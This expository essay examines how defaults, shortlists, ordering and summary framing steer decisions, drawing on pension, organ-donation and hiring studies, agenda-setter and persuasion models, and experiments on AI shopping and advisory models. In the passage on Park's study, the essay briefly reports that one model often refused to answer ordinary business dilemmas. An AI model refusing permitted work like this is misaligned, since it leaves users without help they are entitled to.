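The best-known field study of defaults is *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000). It examines a large health care and insurance company's 401(k), an American workplace pension account into which employees pay part of their salary. New employees originally had to sign up. On 1 April 1998, the company changed the default and began enrolling them automatically, putting 3 percent of their pay into a money market fund unless they opted out.

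After three to fifteen months at the company, 37 percent of people hired in the year before the change were contributing, compared with 86 percent of those hired in the year after it. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same day, which might have explained part of the difference. To check this, Madrian and Shea compared two groups that both had to sign up themselves, one with the old waiting period and one that could join earlier. About 49 percent of each group had joined.

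The default also influenced how much people saved. Of the participants enrolled automatically, 76 percent contributed exactly 3 percent of pay, a rate that only about one in ten participants in earlier groups had chosen. Many would otherwise have saved nothing, but some would have saved more. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12 percent of all the new employees contributed 3 percent but would have joined at a different rate without the default. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent of pay. Multiplying these averages by the participation rates shows that average saving per employee rose only from 2.7 to 3.8 percent of pay, although participation more than doubled.

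Madrian and Shea think that employees stayed at the 3 percent default partly out of inertia and partly because they took it as investment advice. Yet 3 percent seems to have been the standard figure among companies with automatic enrolment, so the employees may have been following advice that nobody meant to give. Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea's warning that automatic enrolment might lower total savings after a few years.

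Automatic enrolment also had a clear benefit. Before the change, 43 percent of white employees and 22 percent of black employees in the comparison group took part. Under automatic enrolment, 88 percent of white employees and 81 percent of black employees did. Participation also rose most among young and low-paid employees, because they had been the least likely to sign up.

In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues measured how much of the extra saving lasted at nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in the contribution rate, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Using the first year's contributions, as early studies had, and assuming that 85 percent of people would accept the automatic increases, they estimated that savings rose by an average of 2.6 percent of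 income. The estimate fell to 0.6 percent of income when they included what people actually did later.

Several things reduced the effect of automatic enrolment and automatic contribution increases on saving. Employees who had to sign up themselves gradually caught up with those whom the firm had enrolled. Many people left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdrew 42 percent of the money in their accounts. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43 percent of employees accepted the first automatic increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. These plans may be unusual, since about 63 percent accepted the first increase in plans run by Vanguard, a large pension administrator. But when Choi and colleagues substituted Vanguard's higher rates, automatic enrolment and increases together still raised saving by only 1.1 percent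 of income.

*The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a blog post about these results, takes its title from a reader's email that described them as the "crown jewel" of the nudge literature losing 76 percent of its effect. That description is fair about savings but misleading about defaults, because automatic enrolment still gets far more people into the plan. How much money they keep in it depends on later steps, which have their own defaults. For example, American law lets an employer close a departing worker's account and pay out the money if the balance is below $1,000, unless the worker asks for a transfer to another retirement account. A worker who does nothing at either step can therefore be enrolled automatically and later cashed out.

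### Organ donation: consent and transplants

In organ donation, a default can change almost everybody's recorded consent without changing how many people donate. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed; when they had to opt out, 82 percent remained donors; and when they had to choose without a default, 79 percent agreed. Most people were apparently willing to donate, so the opt-in default produced the larger gap between recorded consent and what people chose when asked. According to *In the Literature* (2005), Johnson and Goldstein reasoned that a default should have little or no effect on people with strong preferences.

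Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 article, *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, became famous for a chart of consent to organ donation in European countries. In the seven countries with an opt-out default, about 98 percent of people counted as consenting, compared with about 15 percent in the four opt-in countries. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that even eminent psychologists have misinterpreted this result. He quotes Dan Ariely, who described the chart as showing how many people are willing to donate. In an opt-out country, however, the figure includes everyone who hasn't objected, even those who have never thought about it.

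Recorded consent is only one step towards a transplant. A hospital must have the staff and equipment to recover the organs, and in many countries doctors still need the relatives' permission. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) examined Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, the only five countries that had switched to opt-out and had suitable records from before and after. The odds that a person would become a deceased donor rose by about 2.7 percent a year, regardless of the switch. The switch was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the odds, but the uncertainty range ran from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise.

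That comparison has no control group. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) adds one by comparing six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation with 18 that kept opt-in. On average, the switch added 1.2 deceased donors per million people each year, though this increase could be due to chance. Living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 4.6 per million, or 29 percent. In the paper's surveys and experiments, people were less willing to become living donors under opt-out, partly because they believed the new default had already solved the shortage.

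Countries' results varied widely around the averages. Argentina and Wales each gained about five deceased donors per million, while England lost about three. England, Scotland and the Netherlands switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting transplants, so their results are harder to interpret even with a control group.

Comparisons between countries are more favourable to opt-out. Felder and Abbasi found that opt-out countries carried out about 56 transplants per million people from deceased donors each year and opt-in countries about 49, and a difference remained after they adjusted for health spending and religion. But opt-out countries had about half as many transplants from living donors, and the totals were almost identical, at about 62.4 per million. Ten of the 16 opt-out countries have a Catholic majority, compared with two of the ten opt-in countries, which makes it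 difficult to separate the effect of the law from that of culture. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of this research, is more favourable to opt-out than Dallacker and colleagues are, but it also treats the default as one factor among many and recommends investment in transplant services.

Longitudinal studies are more convincing here because they compare each country with its own past. Given their results, switching the default is unlikely to produce anything like the jump in Johnson and Goldstein's chart. A modest benefit is still possible, since two or three extra donors per million would be within the margin of error in Güntürkün and colleagues' study.

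Felder and Abbasi assume that families generally follow the legal default on organ donation when the deceased left no instructions. But Kessler and Roth (2025) cite records from New England in which hospitals recovered organs 32 to 44 percentage points more often when the potential donor had registered. Registered people may have more willing families. Relatives may also treat registration as evidence of what the person wanted, and a failure to opt out would be much weaker evidence. In that case, an opt-out law would change the record but leave the family with most of the practical power.

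### The average effect and publication bias

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out, covering 73,675 people. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations, and where people chose between two options, preselecting one raised the share who chose it by 27 percentage points. The default had a statistically clear effect in the expected direction in 46 comparisons, no clear effect in ten and the opposite effect in two.

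Almost none of the variation between studies came from sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to the next case. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and, less clearly, smaller effects on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two people rate each study for the three reasons people stay with a default. Effects were larger where the default looked like advice or the status quo, but were unrelated to the ratings for effort. Effort may still matter, because few of the studies had made it hard to opt out. Governments sometimes make opting out harder. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

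Studies with striking results are easier to publish, which can inflate the average effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found, if anything, that studies with larger effects were missing. They advise caution because such tests are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early studies.

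A better-known dispute about publication bias concerns nudges in general, which include reminders, simpler letters and information about what other people do, as well as defaults. A large meta-analysis of nudges had reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In 2022, Maier and colleagues reanalysed it and found an average of 0.04 after correcting for publication bias, although the effects varied so much that some nudges could still work well.

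In 2022, DellaVigna and Linos compared nudges published in academic journals with those that two American "nudge units" had tested at scale for governments. The published nudges raised take-up of whatever they promoted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while the government nudges raised it by 1.4. Almost none of the government trials changed a default, so they provide little evidence about defaults, but they give a reason to distrust averages from small published studies, including those on defaults. The pension and organ donation results are more direct evidence because they concern defaults and cover what happened after the first choice.

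### Twelve pills instead of thirty

Savers and organ donors choose for themselves, but defaults also affect the choices doctors make for patients. In 2018, Chiu and colleagues studied an American hospital system that had lowered the default number of opioid pills in its electronic prescribing software from 30 to 12 for prescriptions after surgery. Surgeons could still enter any number, but the median prescription fell from 30 pills to 20.

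This was a before-and-after comparison at a time when many American doctors were already trying to prescribe fewer opioids, so the new default may not explain the whole fall. After the change, only about a quarter of prescriptions were for exactly 12 pills, the new default. The people who set that number could influence how much surgeons prescribed, but surgeons still chose the amount.

Typing "20" over "12" takes a second, so effort alone is unlikely to explain the fall. A surgeon who is unsure how many pills a patient needs may take the default of 12 as a hint about normal practice, or may start from it and adjust. Both pressures are stronger for the loan officer, because her screen presents the default as a recommendation.

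### When software chooses a default for each file

A scoring system can choose a different default for each file, whereas the hospital used the same starting number for everyone. This makes a large difference in the model. Suppose software ticks the right box for 90 percent of the loan files, and its errors are equally common at every value. The officer still reads each file and still loses 4 by departing from the default. She corrects an error only when the value is above 4 or below −4, which is true of 60 percent of the errors. She therefore changes the tick on 6 percent of all files and leaves the wrong box ticked on 4 percent.

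If refusal had been the default for every file, she would have changed 30 percent and left 20 percent wrong. Choosing the default file by file is better for the bank, for most applicants and for her. She now agrees with the software 94 percent of the time, but that doesn't mean it has taken over. If somebody reversed every tick, only 40 percent of the outcomes would change, the same as when one default covered all the files, because she would correct the rest. That protection depends on her continuing to read the files, which she has less reason to do when the software's defaults are right 90 percent of the time.

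Software can also create a default by accident. Suppose the officer used to write every letter to applicants herself, and an approval took as long as a refusal. The bank then installs a language model that drafts a letter to match the recommended outcome. She can now send the carpenter the recommended refusal with one click, but she would have to write an approval from scratch. Departing from the recommendation takes more work than before, even though nobody has changed the outcome field or the lending rules. If the software drafted both letters, most of that extra work would disappear.

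A shopping assistant that fills a basket and waits for the customer to press "buy" gives her all three reasons to stay with the default. Replacing an item takes effort, she may already think of the basket as hers, and she has probably asked the assistant to find the best products, so she has good reason to take its choices as advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults are strongest in consumer choices, which suggests that such baskets could be influential. However, their studies date from 2017 or earlier and mostly concern simpler defaults. A customer can also tell an assistant what she dislikes, which she couldn't do with a ticked box.

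### When people leave the default

People also opt out of defaults because they distrust whoever set them. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which defaults had less influence on people who suspected that the designer's aims differed from their own. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite evidence that an opt-out default can occasionally reduce the number of people who take the preselected option. If the loan officer believed the credit committee cared only about its bonus, she might treat "recommended: decline" as a reason to look at page 31.

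Whether people keep a default also depends partly on whether they notice it. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their sample rejected automatic increases more often than those in Vanguard's plans because the date of each increase was more noticeable. People may keep a default for years if it takes effect once and draws little attention, but a noticeable change every spring gives them a regular chance to reconsider.

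People can also lose money by leaving a default. In Britain, the minimum default pension contribution rose in stages from 2 to 8 percent of income without a significant rise in the number of people who opted out. Anyone who opted out lost the employer's contribution, which had grown from 1 to 3 percent of income. Many of those who stayed may have been making a sensible financial choice, so their staying isn't good evidence of inertia.

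Whoever sets a default therefore has the most practical power when many cases are close, departing from the default takes effort, people trust its source, and nobody revisits the decision later. Several of these conditions hold for the loan officer. The carpenter's 12 percent is near the bank's cutoff, the officer works for the people who ticked the box, and few declined applicants will ask for a second look. The officer's experience weakens the default's influence, because someone who has watched dozens of carpenters repay may feel strongly enough to spend five minutes departing from it.

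The bank could reduce the effect without removing the default. The extra work discourages her from overriding it, so the bank could require a paragraph of reasons for either decision. Approving the carpenter would then take no longer than declining him. But writing the paragraph takes five minutes, and unless the bank also reduced her quota, she would have three minutes left to read each file.

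## Shortlists, rankings and options never shown

A default gives one option an advantage, but preparers can also determine which options are available. The best loan for the carpenter might have large payments in summer, when he earns most, and small ones in winter. The loan officer can't choose that loan, however carefully she reads his file, because her screen offers only "approve" and "decline".

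Control of the option set is the ability to determine which alternatives reach the decision-maker and how easily she finds each one. It takes three forms. A preparer may never create an option, as when nobody at the bank has designed a loan with seasonal payments. A preparer may create an option but not show it, as with the smaller loans that the credit committee reserves for existing customers. Or a preparer may show an option where few people look, as the bank would if it listed the smaller loan ninth in a menu called "other products" on the carpenter's screen.

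The officer can find the ninth entry by scrolling. She can't find a loan that the committee withholds, but an auditor could by comparing her screen with the bank's list of products. The seasonal loan isn't on any list, so nobody can notice that it's missing until someone thinks of it.

*Towards Selection as Power*, a paper from the AI laboratory of the bank Grupo Santander, describes a wider version of this ability. It defines "selection power" as an agent's capacity to influence outcomes by shaping the possible options, controlling which ones it presents, and structuring the framing and reasons that go with them.

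### Take it or leave it

Someone who controls the only proposal can have a great deal of power over a voter who knows all the facts and is free to refuse. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed this with a model of local spending votes in America. A school superintendent, for example, proposes a budget, and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a fallback level set in advance by law.

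A simplified version has one voter and budgets from 0 to 100. The voter's ideal budget is 50, the proposer's is 90, and each prefers budgets closer to their own ideal. The voter accepts any proposal at least as close to 50 as the fallback is. If the fallback is 45, which is 5 away from her ideal, she accepts anything up to 55, so the proposer asks for 55. If the fallback is 20, she accepts anything up to 80, so the proposer asks for 80. If the fallback is 0, she would accept even 100, but the proposer asks for only 90 because that is the proposer's ideal.

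| Fallback | Budgets the voter accepts | Final budget | Distance from the voter's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 | 40 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 (no change) | 20 |

The voter can only accept the proposal or refuse it and get the fallback, so the worse the fallback is for her, the worse a proposal she will accept. She would prefer 50 to 80, but only the proposer can put a budget to the vote. When the fallback is 20, a budget of 80 leaves her no better off than if the vote had failed, because 80 and 20 are equally far from her ideal of 50.

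In each of the first three rows, the voter moves away from the fallback, but it still determines what she gets. A pension default, by contrast, influences the savers who stay with it.

A very bad fallback can also make her wishes irrelevant. With a fallback of 20, if her ideal budget fell from 50 to 40, she would reject anything above 60 and the final budget would drop from 80 to 60, so she still has practical power. With a fallback of 0, however, her ideal could fall from 50 to 45 and the proposer would still get 90.

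Romer and Rosenthal wrote while Congress was considering a bill to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. They expected the reviews to strengthen agencies when most legislators wanted to keep a programme, because the agency could then present a large budget with no funding as the only alternative.

Until 1987, if voters rejected an Oregon school district's proposed budget, the fallback was often zero or very low because it depended on how much the district had spent around 1916. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this guarantee sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

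Some proposers ask for less than voters would approve. In *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987) studied budget votes in 544 New York school districts. They found that large districts behaved more like proposers who want the biggest possible budget, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

The simple model also assumes that the proposer knows exactly what voters will accept and gets one attempt. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) covers uncertain turnout and repeated elections. Inside an organisation, the decision-maker can often also ask for other options. A minister offered a choice between one expensive plan and doing nothing can send the plan back and ask for three more. She is in the voter's position only if she lacks the time or authority to do so.

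### Top row, third column

When a shortlist has more than two entries, as many do, their order can matter. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured how order affects AI systems that shop for people. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and told Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (all since superseded) to choose one for a typical customer. In nearly 4,000 trials per model, with goods from toothpaste to washing machines, they shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings and badges, so differences in quality can't explain the effect of position.

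All three models favoured the top row. Claude would choose a product about 4.5 percent of the time if it appeared in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often if it appeared in the middle of the top row. If customers used Claude or GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double its price without losing sales. If they used Gemini, the seller could raise the price by only 17 percent. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

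Whoever arranges such a page has practical power over what the models buy, but may not know how to use it. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, Claude the two middle ones and Gemini the two on the right. After an update, Gemini's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. In a smaller test with three products at a time, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that being first made a product 16 to 37 percentage points less likely to be chosen across six models, although the smallest of these effects could be due to chance. Having the highest rating made a product 74 to 98 points more likely to be chosen. Order probably matters most when the options look about equally good, much as a default decides the close cases.

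Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers in the same shop, so their experiment can't show whether the models are more or less sensitive to position than people are. Their instructions also gave the models no preferences beyond those of a typical person. Telling the models to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by an "Overall Pick" badge, but position still had some effect.

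A longer list of options does not necessarily lead to better choices. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents shop for customers. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned, and they tended to accept early proposals. In one test, customers benefited 4.3 percent less when GPT-4o received 100 search results instead of three, the smallest decline among the models.

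Checking that the best option made the shortlist is also not enough. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) examines an assistant that shows a customer two products, including the one that suits her best. Comparing the two can still lead her to buy the worse one. The assistant influences her through its choice of the second product, even though it has hidden nothing she would have wanted more.

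Recruiters who use language models face the same problem with order. According to *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), many such systems do better when the matching résumé is near the start of the list. One of the paper's remedies uses a simpler program to compare the words in each résumé with those in the job advertisement and move likely matches to the front before the language model reads the list. This should help on average, but it also gives the simpler program more influence over who gets the job. A good candidate who describes her work in unusual words may start further down, where the language model is more likely to overlook her.

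### From 25,536 applicants to 35

Field experiments in hiring provide better evidence about people who choose from prepared lists. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform whose software interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and rates their skills. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, which has an interest in the results, but the hiring managers who judged the finalists did not know how recruiters had chosen them.

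The first experiment involved 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs who had all completed the software's interview. Some recruiters saw only each applicant's résumé and a score based on it, while others also saw the interview report. Both groups drew up shortlists for the hiring manager. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46 percent passed the manager's interview, compared with 29 percent of those shortlisted without it. With only 140 finalists, the true difference could be from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

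The manager passed roughly 54 percent of skilled candidates, with little difference between those chosen with the report and those chosen without it. Recruiters who had the report sent him more skilled candidates. Excluding the few finalists with the maximum résumé score, 62 percent of those chosen with the report had at least mid-level ratings in all the tested skills, compared with 32 percent of those chosen without it. Giving recruiters different information therefore changed which people the manager passed, although he had the final say and judged candidates the same way.

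In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for one kind of junior programming job. The platform invited 25,536 of them to the software's interview, and about three quarters did not complete it. The recruiters still received everyone's application and could shortlist anybody. They concentrated on the 287 applicants who had completed the interview and passed the platform's threshold, and picked 35 finalists. The other 25,249 stayed on the list, but most were unlikely to be picked. The 35 finalists passed the manager's interview 20 percentage points more often than finalists from the conventional process, although with 70 finalists in total, the gap could be due to chance.

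It is hard to know how many good candidates the employer lost. Applicants who skipped the interview had résumé scores similar to those of applicants who completed it. Five months later, fewer of them reported a new job on LinkedIn (16 percent against 22 percent), which suggests that many were not looking very hard. But Aka and colleagues cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI system would assess cut the number who continued by about 53 percent. The requirement deterred women and the most qualified applicants most, which an employer would not discover by studying only its finalists.

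Filters can also narrow job seekers' choices. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports field experiments with the public employment service in the French region of Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes. The researchers planned to send each job seeker ten recommended vacancies. Under the service's existing scoring method, 15.4 percent would have received none and 49 percent fewer than ten. A close approximation of that method, without its exclusions, produced ten for everyone. A job seeker who received an empty list might reasonably have concluded that there were no jobs for her, when in fact the scoring rules had excluded them.

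### When a vendor's training limits the recommendation

Before a language model recommends options to a manager, its vendor trains it first to predict text, and then to follow instructions and respect values such as honesty and safety. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that this second stage limits which recommendations the model will produce, whatever the customer asks for. Park works at the Bank for International Settlements but writes in a personal capacity.

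The argument starts from how often a model recommends an option, B, when the question is neutral. New circumstances reverse the recommendation only if they push that share below 50 percent. Park measures the distance to an even split with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the model recommends B with probability p when the question is neutral, that distance is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)).

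At p = 0.9, this distance is 0.51 nats. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats. At p = 0.99, the distance is 1.61 nats, so a model that favours B 99 percent of the time is about three times as far from a reversal as one that favours it 90 percent of the time. If the vendor's training allowed shifts of up to 1 nat, a customer with a good reason might reverse the 90 percent model's recommendation but could not reverse the 99 percent model's. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations within that limit.

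To see how far models' choices shift in practice, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. In each dilemma, option B was the one a vendor's values would favour, such as stopping production. Park asked each question 50 times neutrally and 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders' demands, a financial crisis and strong competition.

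| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured B at first | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before the further training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after it | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The two Llama models have the same architecture, so the further training explains most of the difference between them. Among the commercial models, GPT reversed its recommendation in 78 percent of cases involving harm to outsiders and Claude in 11 percent, but neither ever reversed one on physical safety or honesty. A company choosing between vendors is therefore also choosing which recommendations it can get, probably without knowing it.

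In a second study, the Llama models ranked five groups by priority in decisions such as cutting costs. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69 percent of its rankings. Training lowered that share to 28 percent and raised the share that put customers first from 8 to 42 percent. The overall priorities remained about as unequal as before.

These results are weaker evidence of a fixed limit than the formula suggests. In the dilemmas where the untrained Llama favoured B, it chose B only 58 percent of the time on average. A rate that close to 50 percent is easily reversed, so the model's many reversals may reflect a weak initial preference rather than a good response to circumstances. A model that advises against keeping a contaminated plant running, even when competitors are gaining ground, may also be giving good advice. Park deliberately kept the prompts simple, so the experiments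 can't rule out that a detailed explanation would have changed more recommendations. Park also excluded Google's Gemini because it often refused to answer, and did not study organisations that train and run their own models.

Every question included both options, so the experiments tested which one a model would recommend, not which options it would list on its own. If a bank asked a model to draw up the shortlist, the model might well leave out an option it would almost never recommend. This is a plausible extension of Park's result, but it needs testing.

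### A thousand plans instead of ten

Software can also add options. Park considers this one of AI's main attractions for organisations, because coming up with options is often harder than choosing between them. A manager who has thought of three plans may do better with ten from a language model, even if the model misses an eleventh. In Aka and colleagues' first experiment, the software put forward skilled candidates whom recruiters would probably have passed over if they had seen only résumés. We overlook these gains if we count only the options that a preparer leaves out.

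A person who delegates a search can keep much of the benefit even if the searcher has other interests. In Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, an agent examines a number of possible solutions and shows one to the principal, who can accept or reject it. If the principal announces in advance the lowest quality she will accept, and chooses that threshold well, she can always get at least half of what she would have got on average by examining the same number of solutions herself.

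Suppose a minister can score any plan from 0 to 100 once she sees it, and all scores are equally likely. The best of ten plans scores 91 on average. If her adviser examines ten plans and shows her only his favourite, and his tastes are unrelated to hers, that plan scores 50 on average. If she announces that she will reject anything below 79, at least one of the ten will be acceptable about 91 percent of the time. Her average rises to 81 if he then shows her his favourite among the acceptable plans, even counting a rejection as 0. If he always showed her the worst acceptable plan, she would still average more than 71.

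Now suppose software examines 1,000 plans. She can raise the bar to 99 and will almost always get a plan that clears it. Even if the software's aims conflict with hers, this is better than examining ten plans herself.

For this to work, she must be able to recognise a plan worth 99 and know roughly how many plans the software examined. She must also be willing to reject a plan that falls just short, even when she has no other plan. The voter in Romer and Rosenthal's model can't do that, because she accepts anything at least as good as the fallback. If she could commit to rejecting every budget above 55, a proposer facing a fallback of 20 would have to offer 55 instead of 80.

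The thousand plans must also differ from one another. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people's and AI agents' choices from the same lists of options and found the agents' choices less distinctive and less varied. If software that proposes plans shows the same tendency, most of the thousand may be versions of the most popular idea.

Making alternatives easier to draft could also weaken the proposer's power. Romer and Rosenthal trace that power to barriers that stop other people from formulating proposals, including the work involved. The voter could use software to draft a competing budget of 50 and defeat the proposer's 80, provided that the rules let her put it to the vote. The loan officer could ask a language model for a repayment plan that fits the carpenter's summers, and it would probably suggest one in seconds. But her screen would still have only two buttons, and she couldn't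 choose the plan unless the credit committee added a third.

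## Summaries and framing

The loan officer has only two buttons, and her choice between them depends on what she reads about the carpenter. In eight minutes, she mostly reads the half-page summary. The best-known evidence that wording alone can change a choice is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose to save 200 for certain.

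Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 78 percent chose the gamble. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so the wording can easily influence the choice.

The result has replicated well. In 2014, 36 laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 participants, according to *Framing Effect*, a page by FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research. FORRT says framing effects remain among the most replicable in psychology, and lists four replications of findings from the 1981 paper, all successful. In one, Otterbring and colleagues found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases.

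David Mandel, another psychologist, raised a more basic objection. "200 people will be saved" might mean "at least 200", in which case the two groups read about different programmes and could reasonably choose differently. In *Exactly*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) made the numbers exact and still found the effect.

Framing effects are usually smaller than the original percentages suggest. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on biases in language models, cites a meta-analysis by Kühberger that found moderate effects, and work by McNeil and colleagues that documented framing in medical decisions. Most of these experiments give people only a few sentences to go on. The loan officer has training and a 40-page file, so wording, like a default, probably affects her decisions most in close cases.

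### Two missed payments, or twelve

Besides framing, a summary can steer the officer by selection, which changes the facts she sees, or by error, which gives her false ones. Describing the carpenter as having "missed 2 of 36 payments" is framing, and leaving out his contracts is selection. Saying he missed 12 payments would be an error. The line "missed 12 payments and depends on seasonal work" could combine all three.

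Anyone with the file can catch the error by checking the line against the bank statements. The same check would not reveal the missing contracts, because the summary doesn't mention them. To find an omission, someone has to start from the file and look for what the summary leaves out. Framing is even harder to catch, because every fact is present and correct.

In practice, readers can take an omission for a statement. If the software leaves the space under the template's heading "work confirmed for next year" blank, the officer will naturally read the blank as "none".

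### A judge who knows how the evidence was made

An officer who noticed that missing 2 of 36 payments means making 34 on time would not be swayed by that framing. But a summary without errors can still influence a careful reader. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this for a reader who has no biases, makes no mistakes and knows exactly how the other party is trying to influence her.

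A judge convicts when guilt is at least 50 percent likely, and 30 percent of the defendants who come before her are guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate (whom to call as a witness, which forensic tests to run), but the law requires him to report the full result.

In an example with 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent, so without an investigation she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor ran a perfect investigation, she would convict the 30 who are guilty. He gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 flagged defendants are guilty, which just meets the judge's threshold, so she convicts them all.

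| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60 percent of all defendants. Given her threshold and what she has learned, she is right to convict each time. But the last column shows that she gets no more verdicts right than she would have without any investigation, so all the benefit goes to the prosecutor.

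If the judge reasons correctly, her estimates of guilt must average 30 percent across all defendants. They do, because she is certain of innocence in 40 percent of cases and thinks guilt is 50 percent likely in the other 60 percent. This is the only limit on how the prosecutor can arrange her estimates. He gains nothing by making her more than 50 percent sure, since she already convicts at 50 percent, so he keeps her estimate there and gets more convictions.

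The prosecutor can win fewer convictions from a stricter judge. If a share p of defendants is guilty and she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, he can get convictions in a share p/t of cases. With p at 0.3, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts convictions from 60 percent to 33 percent. Robertson extended the model to judges who particularly dread convicting an innocent person, and finds that the prosecutor still benefits even when that dread is extreme, provided he doesn't underestimate it. If he designed his investigation for a threshold of 50 percent and she required 90, she would acquit everybody.

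The bank's officer could be in the judge's position. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants would repay and that she approves a loan only if repayment is at least 90 percent likely. A sales department, which earns a bonus for each loan, controls the summaries and can tell who would repay. It puts the phrase "steady payer" on the files of those 80 applicants and on 8 of the other 20. About 91 percent of the 88 applicants with that phrase would repay, so she approves them all. The bank gains $1,000 on each loan repaid and loses $9,000 on each that fails, so it earns $8,000. It would have earned $80,000 if the sales department had put the phrase only on the 80 good files.

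### Which assumptions an AI summary meets

The courtroom example depends on several assumptions, and summaries written by a language model fit some of them better than others.

| Assumption | Does an AI summary meet it? |
|---|---|
| Both sides know how common each type of case is | Sometimes, if the reader learns how past cases turned out |
| The sender commits to a design in advance | Partly: every file gets the same instructions, but outputs vary and vendors update their models |
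| The reader knows the design | Usually not, unless somebody shows her the instructions and test results |
| The sender reports the result truthfully | Not reliably, because language models make errors |
| The reader has no other information | No, if she has time to open the file |
| The sender designs for a particular outcome | It depends on who wrote the instructions, and why |

Kamenica and Gentzkow list many settings where commitment is realistic, though it sounds like the most demanding of these requirements. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling patients. Their closest parallel to a summary template is an agency that chooses a procedure for scoring hospitals and then applies it to all of them. When readers doubt the commitment, the sender loses influence. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*,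 for example, a central bank with less credibility has less effect on investment because firms no longer take its messages at face value.

The prosecutor also needs to know his audience. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors had persuaded the judge to convict as often as possible, half of those convicted were guilty and nobody else was, so the true rate of guilt is 20 percent. It could be as high as 70 percent if every convicted defendant was guilty and half of those acquitted were too. A software vendor that has never seen a bank's loan outcomes would have a similar problem.

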